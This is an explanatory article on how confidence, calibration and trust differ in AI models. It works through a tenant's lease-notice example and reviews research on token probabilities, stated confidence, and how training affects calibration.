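# User trust, stated confidence and internal probability in AI models

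## The quantities that get called confidence or trust

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to work out how strongly the model favours the answer it gives. The model can also say in its reply how sure it is, and the reader then judges whether to believe the reply. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study different parts of this process. They use the words "confidence", "trust" and "calibration" for different parts of it, so readers can easily mistake a result about one part for a result about another.

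### One answer, several quantities

Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat and asks an AI model how much notice her lease requires: one month, two, three or six. The model answers "two months". Its internal probability for that option is 0.62, and the other three options share the remaining 0.38. The reply states a confidence of 90%. The tenant finds the reply convincing and would put the chance that it is right at 95%. She then either gives her landlord two months' notice or checks the lease first. If she gives notice without checking and the lease requires three months, she will owe rent after she has moved out.

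| Quantity | In the case | Whose it is | What it is about | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | 0.62 | The model's | "Two months" against the other options | Read the token probabilities, given access to them |
| Stated confidence | "90% confident" | The model's, in its reply | Whether the answer is right | Read the reply |
| User's estimate | 95% | The tenant's | Whether this answer is right | Ask her for a number |
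| Trust | She expects the model to get this right, with her rent at stake | The tenant's | The model, for this kind of task | Questionnaires, and inference from what she does |
| Reliance | She sends the letter, or checks first | The tenant's | What she does with the answer | Watch her |
| Trustworthiness | Unknown | The model's | Whether it can do what she trusts it to do | Test it on many such questions |

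The tenant sees the 90% but never the 0.62. The case also doesn't show which of the three numbers is best. If the lease does require two months, 95% came closest to the outcome, but a person who says 95% about everything would come just as close whenever the answer is right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) argues that calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies, is a property of groups of predictions and not of any single answer.

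### Three senses of "confidence"

In the research literature, "confidence" can mean the 0.62, the 90% or the 95%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) uses two of these senses. "Model confidence" is the probability the model assigns to its selected answer relative to the other possible answers. "Human confidence" is a person's assessment of how likely the answer is to be right, based on the model's words alone. The toy example illustrating the paper's method is much like the tenant's case. The model's internal probability for answer C is 0.46, a reader of the explanation gives it 0.95, and the correct answer is A.

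What a model writes about its own certainty is a separate quantity, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, call linguistic confidence. They had 30 publicly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the model's internal probability for the chosen option. Over individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to internal probability in these models. Zhang and colleagues warn that internal probabilities are often miscalibrated themselves, so they may not match how often the model is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*,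 note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusing to answer as signals of confidence, since users read them that way.

Even the computed number is not a single thing. Brom examined two systems, Laya and Jev, which choose among options that a program hands them and return a probability for each. Between them they report three different functions of those probabilities as "confidence":

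- the largest probability, $p_{\max}$;
- the same number rescaled so that an even spread over the $k$ options gives zero, $(k\,p_{\max}-1)/(k-1)$;
- one minus the normalised entropy, $1-H/\log k$, where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the probability spreads over the options.

For the tenant's question, which has four options, the largest probability is 0.62 and the rescaled version is 0.49. The entropy version is 0.22 if the remaining 0.38 is spread evenly over the other three options, and 0.52 if it is all on one of them. A developer could display any of these figures as "confidence" without misreporting it.

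*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not determine, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the capability to keep to a given contract, meaning the specific thing that the user trusts the system to do.

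### Lipton's question

Trust could be defined as the user's own estimate, so that the tenant trusts the model to the extent that she expects it to be right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked whether trust is "simply confidence that a model will perform well". "Confidence" here means a person's belief about the model in general, not about one answer. Lipton was questioning the claim that users need interpretable models, ones whose workings they can understand, in order to trust them. If trust were only this kind of confidence, he pointed out, good test results would be enough to show that a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose.

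If trust is just expected performance, it gives no reason to ask for interpretability, so anyone who wants interpretability for the sake of trust has to say what else trust involves. Lipton offers several candidates. A person might feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if understanding it has no practical use. Or the aims and conditions of real use might differ from those of training, so that test accuracy is no longer the performance that matters. For example, people may trust a model that forecasts crime rates for allocating police officers to predict accurately, but not to account for racial biases in its training data. Trust might also mean comfort in handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Handing over control makes results no worse if the model errs only where people would err too, but if it errs where people would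 have been right, human supervision may always keep some advantage.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this idea with a binary classifier that is right half the time. Suppose an explanation reveals that it is right more often for some groups of people than for others. Its accuracy has not changed, but the user can now anticipate which of its outputs are correct. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness differs from trust in its general performance, because it depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate correct cases from incorrect ones.

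This seems right, and it answers the claim that overall accuracy would suffice, but it is a weaker argument for interpretability. The same paper concedes in a footnote that calibrated probabilities can produce the same effect. With a good number beside each answer, the tenant could know when to open her lease without knowing how the model works. "Good" needs two definitions here.

### Calibration and discrimination

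A confidence signal is calibrated if, among the answers that carry confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Researchers usually measure the shortfall by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

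Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so it does not show whether confidence was too high or too low.

Discrimination is the degree to which a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC), and one can compute it without drawing the curve. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random: the AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. With $N_+$ correct answers, $N_-$ incorrect ones, and confidences $C_i$ and $C_j$,

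$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\Bigl(I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the term for ties. On that version a signal that never varies scores 0, although they too describe 0.5 as the chance level, so the half point matters for what follows.

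### Ten answers, six of them correct

Suppose the tenant asks the same model ten more questions. It answers six correctly and states 90% confidence after every answer. All ten answers fall in one bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 24 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUC is 12/24, or 0.5. The stated confidence is too high and doesn't help her find the four errors.

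The internal probabilities behind the same ten answers are 0.8 on five answers, four of them correct, and 0.4 on the other five, two of them correct. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. For the AUC, count the pairs:

- The four correct answers at 0.8 each outrank the three incorrect ones at 0.4, which makes 12 wins.
- There are 10 ties: the four correct answers at 0.8 tie with the one incorrect answer there, and the two correct answers at 0.4 tie with the three incorrect ones there.
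- The two correct answers at 0.4 each lose to the incorrect answer at 0.8.

The total is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Two further signals for the same ten answers help distinguish the measures. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). A lower score is better.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
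|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten (stated) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five (internal) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

If 60% of a model's answers were correct, a model that wrote "60%" after every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the tenant still couldn't tell which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about a constant 0.7 with 70% of answers correct. This also qualifies the footnote about the coin-like classifier, where reporting 0.5 on every case would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which outputs to believe. The probabilities also have to discriminate, which means they tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Conversely, adding 0.1 to every internal probability spoils the calibration without changing the ranking.

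Researchers disagree about whether ranking or scale matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence by AUC because stated confidence is often off-scale even where it may rank answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less interpretable and less useful for deployment. Which property matters more probably depends on who is reading the number. A developer with a record of past answers can correct the scale, for instance by treating every 0.9 as 0.6, but can't produce a ranking this way if the model gives every answer the same confidence. The tenant has one reply and no record, so she needs the number to be right as it stands.

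A weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If the model instead gets two out of five answers right at 0.8 confidence and four out of five right at 0.4, a single bin has average confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.4.

Some real models produce something close to the constant 90%. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that small models gave numerical ratings at the top of the scale in 87 to 97% of responses, with AUCs between 0.527 and 0.683. Ratings this uniform can still score above chance. In the ten-answer example, if the model had written "80%" after one of its wrong answers and "90%" after the other nine answers, the AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. Larger models can also give uninformative ratings. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026),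 which tested six frontier models on judging an author's age, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence carried almost no information about individual answers. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, a weak 0.12. The task is unusual, so these figures may not apply to others.

Both formulas can be applied to numbers from either a person or a model. Steyvers and colleagues computed an AUC of 0.751 for the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.589 for the estimates of people who had read its explanations.

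### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated trust

A person's estimates can therefore be well or badly calibrated in the sense defined above. Lee and See use "calibration" differently, for the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe trust calibration as a match between the perceived and the actual trustworthiness of a system. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses both senses within one review of earlier work, so the reader has to check the neighbouring noun to see which is meant. Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness and describe a gap between stated and internal confidence as misalignment.

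*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while a person uses a system, writes trust calibration as a formula that one can set beside ECE:

$$\Delta_t=\mathcal{H}_t-\mathcal{M}_t$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust at time $t$, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. Trust counts as well calibrated if the gap $\mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$ is from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. A gap above $\tau$ is over-trust, and a gap below $-\tau$ is under-trust. The designer sets the threshold $\tau$, making it smaller where more is at risk.

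The two formulas have no inputs in common. Computing ECE requires only a list of confidences and a record of which answers were right, so it does not need a user. The CRiDiT gap compares estimates of a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness, and can be computed even if the system gives no probabilities with its answers. Probabilities and frequencies already share a scale, but researchers have to construct one for trust and trustworthiness, so the size of the gap depends partly on how they construct it. Much of the empirical work does not construct such a scale. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), it still measures trust by a single overall self-report, and a high score on a questionnaire cannot show whether the trust was too high.

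Either kind of calibration can hold without the other. If the tenant has learned from experience that about six in ten of the model's "90%" answers are right, her trust may match what the model can do, even though its stated confidence still has an ECE of 0.3. Another user might have a model whose stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but ignore them and send every letter unchecked.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses "trust" in another way, as a weight on the AI's report. The paper's model multiplies the log-odds of the reported probability by this weight. A weight of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, a smaller one moves it towards even odds, and a larger one makes it more extreme. If the tenant starts from even odds, has no evidence of her own, and believes 95% after reading "90%", her weight is about 1.34. The paper treats any weight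 other than 1 as misplaced trust, which is reasonable given its assumption that the AI reports a calibrated probability. For a model that is right six times in ten when it writes "90%", the appropriate weight would be about 0.18.

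## What a model's internal probabilities measure

The 0.62 in the tenant's case began as a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all the possible next tokens into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, the sum runs over all tokens, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. The softmax does this to any list of scores, so its output always looks like probabilities, whether or not it is calibrated.

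### Rescaling changes the number but not the answer

Suppose a model gives two options scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the higher-scoring option gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. At temperature 2, the scores shrink to 1 and 0.5, and that option's probability falls to 0.62. A very high temperature would bring it close to 0.5, and a very low one close to 1. The same option has the higher score at any temperature, so the model picks it, and is right equally often, whether its probability is 0.73 or 0.62.

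In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) adjusted the temperature to correct overconfident classifiers. They took labelled examples that the network had not trained on and chose the temperature that best fitted the correct labels. For one image classifier with 110 layers, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predictions. More flexible corrections exist, but in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that any other correction linear in the scores can change the model's answers.

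All this holds for a single choice among options. When a model writes longer text, the software applies the temperature at each token and then usually picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A new temperature changes how often each answer appears, and it can change which string is most probable. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Each has two possible continuations, and the more probable one has probability 0.6 after A and 0.95 after B. The most probable string starts with B (0.38, compared with 0.36 for the most probable string starting with A). At a temperature of 0.5, the most probable string starts with A (0.48, compared with 0.31 for B). Mattei and Loureiro construct a similar two-token model in which raising the temperature makes the text more predictable over part of the range.

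### Four ways to read out a confidence

| Read-out | How to compute it | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Option-token probability | Compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token | The model picking this option, if it picks one of those on offer |
| Sequence probability | Multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens | The model writing exactly this string |
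| P(True) | Show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" | The model replying "true", if it replies with one of the two |
| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning, and measure the spread over the groups | Not a probability: it is low when most answers agree in meaning |

Every entry in the last column is about what the model would write. None is the probability that the answer is correct.

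Steyvers and colleagues got option-token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 by reading the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, keeping the four letters and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling can hide how much probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose the tenant's model gives the letter for "two months" a probability of 0.31 as the next token and the other three letters a combined 0.19. The remaining 0.50 goes to words that could open a reply, such as "The" or "Sure". Dividing 0.31 by the letters' total of 0.50 gives the 0.62. The four rescaled numbers would add up to 1 even if all four options were wrong.

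The probability of a sequence shrinks as it gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.12. A long correct answer can therefore have a lower probability than a short wrong one.

P(True) comes closest to the question a user would ask. Steyvers and colleagues used it for GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions, which have no lettered options to compare. But it is still a token probability, and it can change for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. On average, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

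Semantic entropy deals with the fact that one answer can take many wordings. Suppose a model that has to name the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. The likeliest string has a probability of only 0.5, but two of the strings mean the same thing, and that meaning has 0.8. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy over the three strings is about 1.03 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Over the two meanings it is 0.50 nats, so about half of the original entropy came from the choice of wording.

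A real model can phrase an answer in too many ways to list, so Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, used a second model to group those with the same meaning, and estimated each group's probability from the sequence probabilities of its members. Their printed formula averages $-\ln p$ over the groups without weighting by probability and would give 0.92 in the Paris example, so entropies from different papers may not be comparable. Semantic entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong, and would be zero for a model that wrote "Lyon" every time.

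### When the probabilities match accuracy

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. "Paris" gets a high probability because it often follows questions about the capital of France. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must also add up to 1, so "Paris", "It" and "The" can't all have a high probability, even though each can begin a correct reply. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) makes this point in arguing that raw token probabilities must be converted before they can represent the probability that a continuation is valid.

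A model's probabilities can still be wrong when it is limited to a fixed set of answers. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) rescaled a model's probabilities over three market states, labelled Bull, Bear and Crisis. The model put almost all the probability on Bear, while an independent reference calculation put most of it on Bull. A correction fitted on other cases recovered much of the missing probability. This single example does not show how common such errors are.

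Even so, the probabilities of base models, which have had only pre-training, often come close to their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions with two possible answers, the model gives its favourite 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The average penalty is

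$$-(0.6\ln 0.7+0.4\ln 0.3)\approx 0.696$$

If the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6 instead, the penalty would fall to 0.673, the lowest value possible. This improvement is easy, so training should make it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training makes such easy improvements, and they support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

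There is a complication, because the model writes one token at a time. To lower the total probability of every answer that means "Paris", it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, and for that it needs some estimate of where its own answer is heading. The explanation therefore predicts calibration under three conditions:

- the model trained on a cross-entropy loss;
- the questions resemble its training data;
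- it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will spread over different meanings.

It doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues gave models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters questions from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. On mathematics problems, the researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Models for which this worked well were also better calibrated, as the third condition predicts.

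Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers are badly overconfident. In one of their training runs, the loss on test data got worse while the test error was still falling, from 29% to 27%. Developers who care only about accuracy would keep training at that point. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that language models are better calibrated because their developers watch the test loss instead and stop training before it rises.

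### What post-training does

The models that most people use have also had post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for replies that people prefer or that pass a check. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training can hurt calibration even as accuracy improves. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) showed that the same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

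More recently, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE of the option-token probabilities, computed over all four options, averaged 0.062 for the base versions, 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions without the chat format and 0.220 with it, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma. P(True) also became less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.10 for the base versions and 0.29 for the tuned ones in chat format. The comparison needs both versions of each model, so it does not directly cover closed commercial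 systems.

A simple example shows how training on rewards can make a model's probabilities too high. Suppose a model's favourite answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right, its only alternative has a 40% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite a fraction $q$ of the time, its average reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$. Under cross-entropy, the best value would have been $q=0.6$. Training on the reward alone therefore pushes the model towards giving its favourite every time, with a probability near 1 but an accuracy of 60%. Rewards based on human preferences can add to the problem, because reward models, which imitate people's ratings, gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were right in earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

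If this is the cause, instruction tuning on example replies should harm calibration less, because it usually keeps the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version tuned on examples were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour whichever of two replies people preferred. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO led to the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

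However, tuning on examples can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found visible overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) discusses the possible reason that the test questions differ from the tuning examples. That would fit the explanation from pre-training, since cross-entropy favours calibration only on data similar to the training data.

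*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUC than their base versions on all three confidence measures it used. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in the same family, with the smaller Qwen3 model's ECE rising from 0.04 to 0.24 after post-training. Differences in the questions and in how each group obtained its confidence figures may explain the conflict, but "post-training ruins calibration" is too strong as a general rule. On balance, the evidence still suggests that developers should expect some loss of calibration and test for it.

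A later correction can restore much of the calibration lost in post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust the confidence of a post-trained one. With a small Gemma model as the base model, the ECE of GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The lower ECE does not show whether discrimination also improved.

### Long reasoning and unfamiliar questions

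Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the answer token measures. Once the reasoning has ended with "so the notice period is two months", the answer is nearly fixed, and a probability of 0.99 mostly reflects agreement with the preceding text. Most of the uncertainty is in the reasoning, where a different step could have led to a different answer. Measuring that uncertainty requires sampling several complete chains.

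Nakkiran and colleagues did this and found that reasoning worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. If 30 of 50 chains reach the correct answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6, but the accuracy is close to 100% if the most common answer is correct on nearly every question. The third condition fails here because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem cannot predict its answer before it starts. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set.

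Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this makes models far too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the training changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they propose training the two separately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead describes a method that reserves a pair of tokens for confidence, reads the confidence from their relative probability, and trains that number directly to predict whether the answer is right. It reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on mathematics and code. The two papers may not contradict each other. The conflict could concern the probability of the answer itself, while the reserved tokens supply a separate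 number that can be low even when the model is certain to write that answer.

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for every read-out. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on data like their training examples and on harder data from other sources. The models were well calibrated on the familiar data. On the unfamiliar data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older comparison models. Temperature scaling further improved calibration on the familiar data, but the unfamiliar data needed label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. Temperature scaling assumes that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same source as the test cases, as Guo and colleagues had already stated.

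Common misconceptions may also cause miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around such misconceptions, though they did not test this. Similarly, a model asked about an unusual lease might give "two months" a high probability because that period was common in the leases it trained on, even if this tenant's lease requires a different one.

### Who can see the numbers

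Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities. Users of a commercial service can read only those the provider's API returns. Steyvers and colleagues received the five most likely tokens from the APIs they used. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* calls this kind of response a truncated probability record. If one of the four option letters is missing from the top five, a developer knows only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's.

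If the service returns the probability of every option, a developer can apply temperature scaling without the original scores. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer. A developer who gets no probabilities can ask the same question many times and count how often each meaning comes up, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with 50 samples. They note that needing so many samples limits the method's practical use.

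Users have less access to a model's internal probabilities than developers do. Zhang and colleagues point out that many deployed systems don't expose internal signals, so people can see only what the model writes about its own confidence. Most users can therefore respond to the internal probabilities only to the extent that the wording of the reply reflects them.

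## What a model's stated confidence tracks

The model writes the "90%" in the tenant's reply token by token, just as it writes "two months". When it reaches the number, it might give "90" a probability of 0.5, "95" 0.3 and "80" 0.2, so on another run it could write "95%" about the same answer. No step copies the 0.62 into the reply. The stated number may still reflect the 0.62, because the same network produces both, but training and the wording of the prompt also affect it.

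### Asking for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several ways of asking a model for its confidence. Some prompts asked for an answer and a probability together, while others asked for the probability in a second turn, after the model had answered. Others asked for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number. Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean. The other used the share of the model's answers that were right when it used the phrase on separate questions. For GPT-4 on science exam questions, the survey values gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.148, and the measured values gave 0.028.

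When models state their confidence as a number, the number tends to be high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed two small models photographs of food, some of them darkened, blurred or compressed, and asked them to identify the dish from four options. One, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In the darkest condition, its accuracy was 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The other model hardly ever gave a number, whatever the prompt.

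Nobody has isolated the cause of this clustering. One possible cause is that reward models tend to score confident replies higher, but that can't explain why small base models' scores cluster too. In a study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide to internal probability. They also varied the prompt. When the worked examples in the prompt all had the same confidence score, the models' own scores clustered more closely, and very high example scores raised them. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text always raised stated confidence and weakened its link to internal probability. Asking the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference. These results suggest that models produce confidence scores by following patterns in text rather than by reading their internal probabilities.

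### Agreement with the internal probability

Zhang and colleagues tested association, closeness and calibration separately, because two sets of numbers can agree on one measure and disagree on another. Suppose a model's internal probabilities for three answers are 50%, 60% and 70%, and its stated confidences are 80%, 90% and 100%. The two are perfectly associated because they rise together, but they aren't close, because each stated confidence is 30 percentage points above the internal probability. Calibration depends instead on how many of the answers are right.

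The researchers applied all three tests to eight classification tasks, ranging from grammar to general knowledge, with at most 200 questions from the larger ones. On two further tasks, where the models wrote free-form answers, the researchers tested only the association between stated confidence and semantic entropy. The table gives the averages for the classification tasks.

| Test | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
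|---|---|---|
| Association (correlation over individual questions; higher is better) | 0.172 | 0.118 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| ECE of stated confidence (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.191 |

The difference in association just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the difference in distance just meets it (p = 0.044). The difference in calibration is much clearer. Stated confidence was therefore less well calibrated with instruction tuning, and perhaps linked slightly more closely to the internal probability.

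Averages can make the link between stated confidence and internal probability look stronger than it is. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.483, compared with 0.135 over individual questions. Much of the higher correlation came from combining base and instruction-tuned models, since the instruction-tuned models had higher values on both measures. The correlation of averages was 0.261 within the base models and −0.005 within the instruction-tuned models. A developer who wants to know which answers to check needs the correlation over individual questions.

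The spread of the stated ratings explained much of the difference between models. Models with more varied ratings had higher correlations, but their ratings were also further from the internal probability, so more variation improved the ranking without improving the scale. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that passes on only some of the internal signal.

Even a lossy confidence signal can be useful. In a small demonstration with one model, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times and the answers were combined by voting. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three levels of stated confidence raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The weighting used only the relative size of the scores, so their poor calibration mattered less.

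A correlation of 0.135 between a model's internal probability and its stated confidence is consistent with two explanations. The model may be reporting its internal probability with a lot of noise, or most of the stated number may come from something else. Calling stated confidence a lossy channel assumes the first explanation.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which is only loosely tied to whether the answer is right.

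In the first phase of his experiment, the model answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates how likely its answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions the second phase, when the model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit or abstain. Committing sends the answer to a fictitious user, and abstaining replaces it with "I don't know". The standard prompt urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option.

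Each confidence signal then has two things to predict, and Kumaran compares how well it does on each:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the AUC for ranking committed answers above withheld ones, and the second is the AUC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. He calls the difference the decision-truth gap. A positive gap means the signal is better at predicting whether the model will commit to an answer than whether the answer is correct.

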